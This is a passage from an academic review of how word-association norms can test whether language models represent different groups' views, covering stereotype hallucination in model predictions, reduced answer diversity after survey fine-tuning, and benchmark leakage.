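Van Loon and colleagues showed the main difficulty in a preliminary study, in which they asked 200 people for five positive, five negative and five neutral words that America brought to mind. Thirty words came up at least three times in more than one category, and *money* and *capitalism* did so in each of the three. A norm that lists *capitalism* as a response to *America* therefore doesn't show whether people meant it as praise. Judges who saw only the word could not classify it reliably.

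The problem can be written as a formula. If v is a value, such as approving of capitalism, then the share of people who hold it is:

P(v) = Σ_r p(r | c) · P(v | r)

Norms record associative strength, which is the share of people who give a particular response to a cue. They don't record what share of those people hold a given value. Suppose 10% of people answer *America* with *capitalism*, and half of them approve of capitalism. A model that gave this answer 10% of the time but criticized capitalism whenever anyone asked about it would match the norm exactly and misrepresent the half who approve.

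People can also share a value but associate different things with it. As van Loon and colleagues point out, most Americans value hard work, but people in rural Wisconsin connect it with a toughness that they think city dwellers neither understand nor value. To separate what a word means to people from how much they like it, van Loon and colleagues showed participants eight words of similar tone at a time and asked which four belonged most with *America*. This made everyone choose the same number of positive, negative and neutral words, so the choices could not just express approval. Researchers could give models the same task.

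Many associations have little to do with values. Some come from idioms, such as *red tape*, and others from how common a word is or what has been in the news, as when *quarantine* became a response to *isolated*. Szalay and Bryson partly corrected for differences in vocabulary by grouping synonyms before comparing. They treated one group saying *Black* where another says *Negro* as a difference in terminology, but if one group used all such words more often, they inferred that it was more inclined to identify people by race. Grouping works for synonyms but would not detect an idiom.

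Another reason a single association is weak evidence about an individual is that people's responses change. When the same people were tested again with Szalay and Bryson's method, an average response had only a 32% chance of recurring. Early responses were more stable than later ones, and group totals were more stable still, because when one person dropped a word, others often gave it. The norms are therefore better evidence about groups than about individuals.

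Durstewitz is more hopeful about individuals, and reports that in earlier work, a person's understanding of a concept, measured from short written responses, predicted their judgments of what was typical of it. But judging what is typical is not the same as judging what is good. CultureSteer's results don't establish a link between the two either, because they show only what training on the norms can do. At most, we can reasonably conclude from a match that the model has learned what comes to mind for a group. Finding out what the group thinks of it requires asking directly, as Szalay and Bryson did when they had participants rate each cue from −3 to 3.

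### Groups that differ more in a model than in life

A model may also produce differences between groups where none exist. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested this with four Rorschach inkblots and eight abstract artworks, chosen because they have no agreed meaning. They showed 300 people four images each and asked them to name three objects, three concepts and a feeling that each image brought to mind. For each of five pairs of contrasting groups, such as Republicans and Democrats or morning and night people, 300 other participants predicted what the two groups would say.

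OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-11B did both tasks. For the direct task, the prompt gave the model an identity, such as "You are a Republican". Zhao and colleagues repeated each prompt 80 times across four temperatures. People's associations were more varied than either model's, as measured by entropy, for every contrast in both tasks.

Zhao and colleagues measured how different the groups' answers were by showing each set of seven words to the same two models and asking which of the two groups it came from. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when GPT-4o mini was the judge.

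| Whose answers | Politics | Gender | Extrovert or introvert | City or country | Morning or night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, for themselves | 49.3 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| People, predicting groups | 65.0 | 74.8 | 77.1 | 74.9 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, with an identity | 50.5 | 50.9 | 77.3 | 55.6 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, predicting groups | 90.4 | 84.9 | 99.9 | 95.4 | 97.0 |
| Llama, with an identity | 64.0 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 65.0 |
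| Llama, predicting groups | 79.3 | 90.4 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 85.7 |

People's own answers gave almost no indication of which group they belonged to. Their predictions exaggerated the differences between groups, and the models' predictions exaggerated them much more. The results were similar, though usually slightly less extreme, when Llama was the judge.

Zhao and colleagues describe people's predictions as "stereotype exaggeration" because they amplify weak tendencies in the real answers. A model would be exaggerating in this sense if it overstated how many Chinese people connect white with sadness, since some of them do. They describe the models' predictions as "stereotype hallucination" because the predicted differences neither amplify tendencies in the models' own first answers nor reflect how the groups really differ. An example would be a model predicting that Republicans see eagles in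 an inkblot and Democrats see bridges, when neither group does so more than the other. When Zhao and colleagues mapped the answers by meaning, people's predictions stayed close to people's own associations, while the models' predictions often moved to a different part of the map.

The percentages probably overstate the contrast. Neither judge had been trained on people's answers, so each would easily spot group differences that fit a stereotype but miss real ones that did not. A program trained on people's answers, like the one that guessed nationality from color associations, would be a better check on how alike the groups are. The prediction task also began with a false claim that research had found differences between the groups, which encouraged both people and models to look for some.

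Zhao and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a real participant's answers to three images and asked it to predict that person's answers to a fourth. Its answers became more varied but were still more alike than people's. The abstract calls this fine-tuning and concludes that hallucination persists, but the researchers only changed the prompt, and they did so only for the direct task, where the model correctly showed little difference between groups. The check is therefore good evidence that the model's answers vary too little between individuals, but it provides no evidence about stereotypes in predictions.

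A test of steerable pluralism that uses association norms should not reward a model just for making groups easy to tell apart. The target should be how distinguishable people's own answers are, which was 49% for politics here and may be higher for other cues. The wording of the request also matters. GPT-4o estimated poll percentages fairly well when asked for them, but a request for "what Republicans would say" invites the most distinctive words and leaves out how few Republicans would say them.

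### Closer fit with less variety

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) found a different way a good score can be misleading. They trained six open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then had each model answer as real respondents who were not in the training data, giving it details such as the person's country, age, education and social class. They measured how close the model's answers were to the real people's (fit) and how much its answers differed between people from different countries (diversity).

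Training improved every model's fit, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. Diversity fell, from a range of 17.5 to 31.2 before training to a range of 0.5 to 10.6 after it, compared with 37.9 for the real respondents. People gave an average of 3.6 different answers to a question, while the trained models gave 1.1 to 1.7. On a question about how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people answered "somewhat", but nearly every trained model produced "not very much" every time.

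The scoring helps to explain how this can happen. On a scale with K options, the fit between answers a and b is:

fit = 1 − |a − b| ÷ (K − 1)

On the trust question, 26.9% of people seem to have answered "not very much" and 15.4% "not at all", leaving about 4% for complete trust. A model that drew its answers at random in those proportions would score 0.73 on average. A model that always gave the answer "somewhat" would score higher, at 0.79, and so would one that always gave "not very much", at 0.74, even though that is not the most common answer. Recall scores for word associations have a similar weakness.

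Zhang and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of zero, which may account for much of the collapse. If a model learned from the training data that a person's country and age barely predict their answer to some question, its probabilities could match people's perfectly, but at a temperature of zero it would still give the same top answer for everyone. The training and test data also seem to have used the same 31 questions, so the models could learn which answer usually scores best on each. The figure of 37.9 reflects individual as well as cultural differences, because two people from different countries also disagree for the same reasons neighbors do.

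A diversity score of 0.5 means that one of the models gave nearly the same answers whatever country it was told to represent, yet its fit still improved. Averages can also hide a group whose fit got worse. When Zhang and colleagues left Americans and Australians out of the training data, all six models became 3% to 24% worse at representing the Nigerian group that they had fitted least well. Spectrum Tuning improved fit to human distributions without losing variety, so better fit does not have to make answers less varied. A researcher who reports a match with the norms should also report the spread of the model's answers and the differences between groups.

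### When an assistant should match human proportions

Even a perfect match with human proportions can be the wrong behavior for an assistant. Those proportions suit a simulated survey, where the answers stand in for a population, but in conversation each user sees only one answer. An assistant that matched Americans on whether freedom or equality matters more would answer "freedom" to 77% of its users and "equality" to the other 23%, at random. Although the answers taken together would represent the population fairly, no user would be better informed.

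For most questions of this kind, the assistant only needs to be able to describe the proportions. Suppose someone planning an event in China asks whether white flowers might seem sad. A model that sampled from the color survey would mention sadness to three users in ten. It would be more useful to tell every user that a sizeable minority associate white with sadness and that white is common at funerals. This is also the easier goal, because some models can already state a distribution much better than they can sample from it.

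A reasonable objection is that users don't always want a summary. If hundreds of millions of people ask for a single word and get the same one, the assistant may make their writing more alike. Yang and colleagues found that models fell furthest behind people on the less typical responses, which a writer looking for ideas is least likely to think of alone. This is a good argument for variety but a weaker one for matching human proportions, since a poet gains little from an assistant that compares time to a river exactly as often as other people do.

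One request can call for both consistency and variety. In an example from Dhingra, a user asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The assistant should be consistent about drug interactions and dangerous doses but offer a range of treatments. Dhingra's framework identifies such conflicts but does not prescribe how to resolve them.

A match with the norms also leaves open which group's proportions a model should reproduce. Using the cleaned English norms in effect makes that choice, by giving Americans about half the weight. A worldwide average has its own problems, such as greatly understating how many Greeks associate purple with sadness. The person relying on the answer can usually best name the group, since a designer knows whether a poster is for Athens or Lagos. If nobody names one, the model falls back on the developer's default, which the developer should disclose. The people being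 simulated also have an interest in the choice, particularly if a business or government will use the simulated answers instead of asking them.

### Answers that are common but harmful

The usual reply to the problem of slurs and demeaning stereotypes in the norms is that limits come first. A developer decides which responses r the model should never give to a cue c, and it then matches people on the rest:

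q(r | c) = p(r | c) ÷ (1 − b)

Here b is the combined share of the excluded answers. The total variation distance between the new distribution and the original is exactly b. Excluding the slur that some people gave for *black* in the 1910 norms raises the share for *white* from 33.9% to 34.1% and creates a distance of 0.006, far below the noise floor. Researchers should remove the same answers from the human table before scoring, or they will count the model's omission of them as an error.

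This settles the easy cases, but stereotypes are harder because the offense lies in the pairing of cue and response. *Lazy* is a harmless response to *cat* and a demeaning one to *immigrant*, so a single list of banned words will not work. For cues that name a group of people, the excluded share may also be large enough that the choice of what to exclude affects the result. A broad limit can also do harm, and Dhingra cites evidence that reward models, which score a model's replies during training, penalize African American English. Someone studying prejudice may also need to know how common a harmful association is, and the assistant can report that without making the association itself.

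### Norms that models have already seen

A match is weaker evidence of pluralism if the model was trained on the norms. Anyone can download large sets of association norms, and several teams have deliberately trained models on them. Zhao and colleagues mention leaked test data as a possible reason some models predict survey responses well. No published study appears to have measured how much of the association norms current models have memorized.

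Leakage of the norms into training data makes a model's success harder to interpret than its failure. Even if Qwen was trained on the norms, giving only *sand* for *beach* is still a failure to reproduce human variety. Leakage is a greater concern when a model is asked to state the percentages, because it could have memorized them from a table and still be unable to estimate them for a new word.

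Collecting new answers to the old cues would help to detect memorization. Even the true population shares would differ from the published sample by the noise floor. If a model's probabilities were consistently much closer to the sample than the noise floor, the model would be reproducing accidents of who took part, and it would fit a new sample less well. Changes in associations over time could also worsen that fit, so researchers should look closely at answers that only one person gave. These seldom recur in a new sample, so a model that favors the particular ones in the published file has probably memorized them.

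New cues are a stronger safeguard, as long as the human answers stay private. They are not completely independent of the old norms, because a word that was never a cue may appear many times as a response. A model that has seen *sand* given as a response to *beach* has a weak hint about how people respond to *sand*, because associations are often much weaker in one direction than the other. De Deyne and colleagues used both safeguards when they tested the Llama model they had trained.

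If the answers are kept private, other researchers cannot check the scoring or look for errors in the sample. One solution is for an independent group to hold the data, score models on request and publish each set of cues when it is replaced. Testing a model through a company's servers also reveals the cues to that company, which could then collect its own human answers to them, so each set would be useful only for a limited time. Regular replacement would also let researchers sample people whom the existing norms miss and ask them what they think of the things that come to mind.
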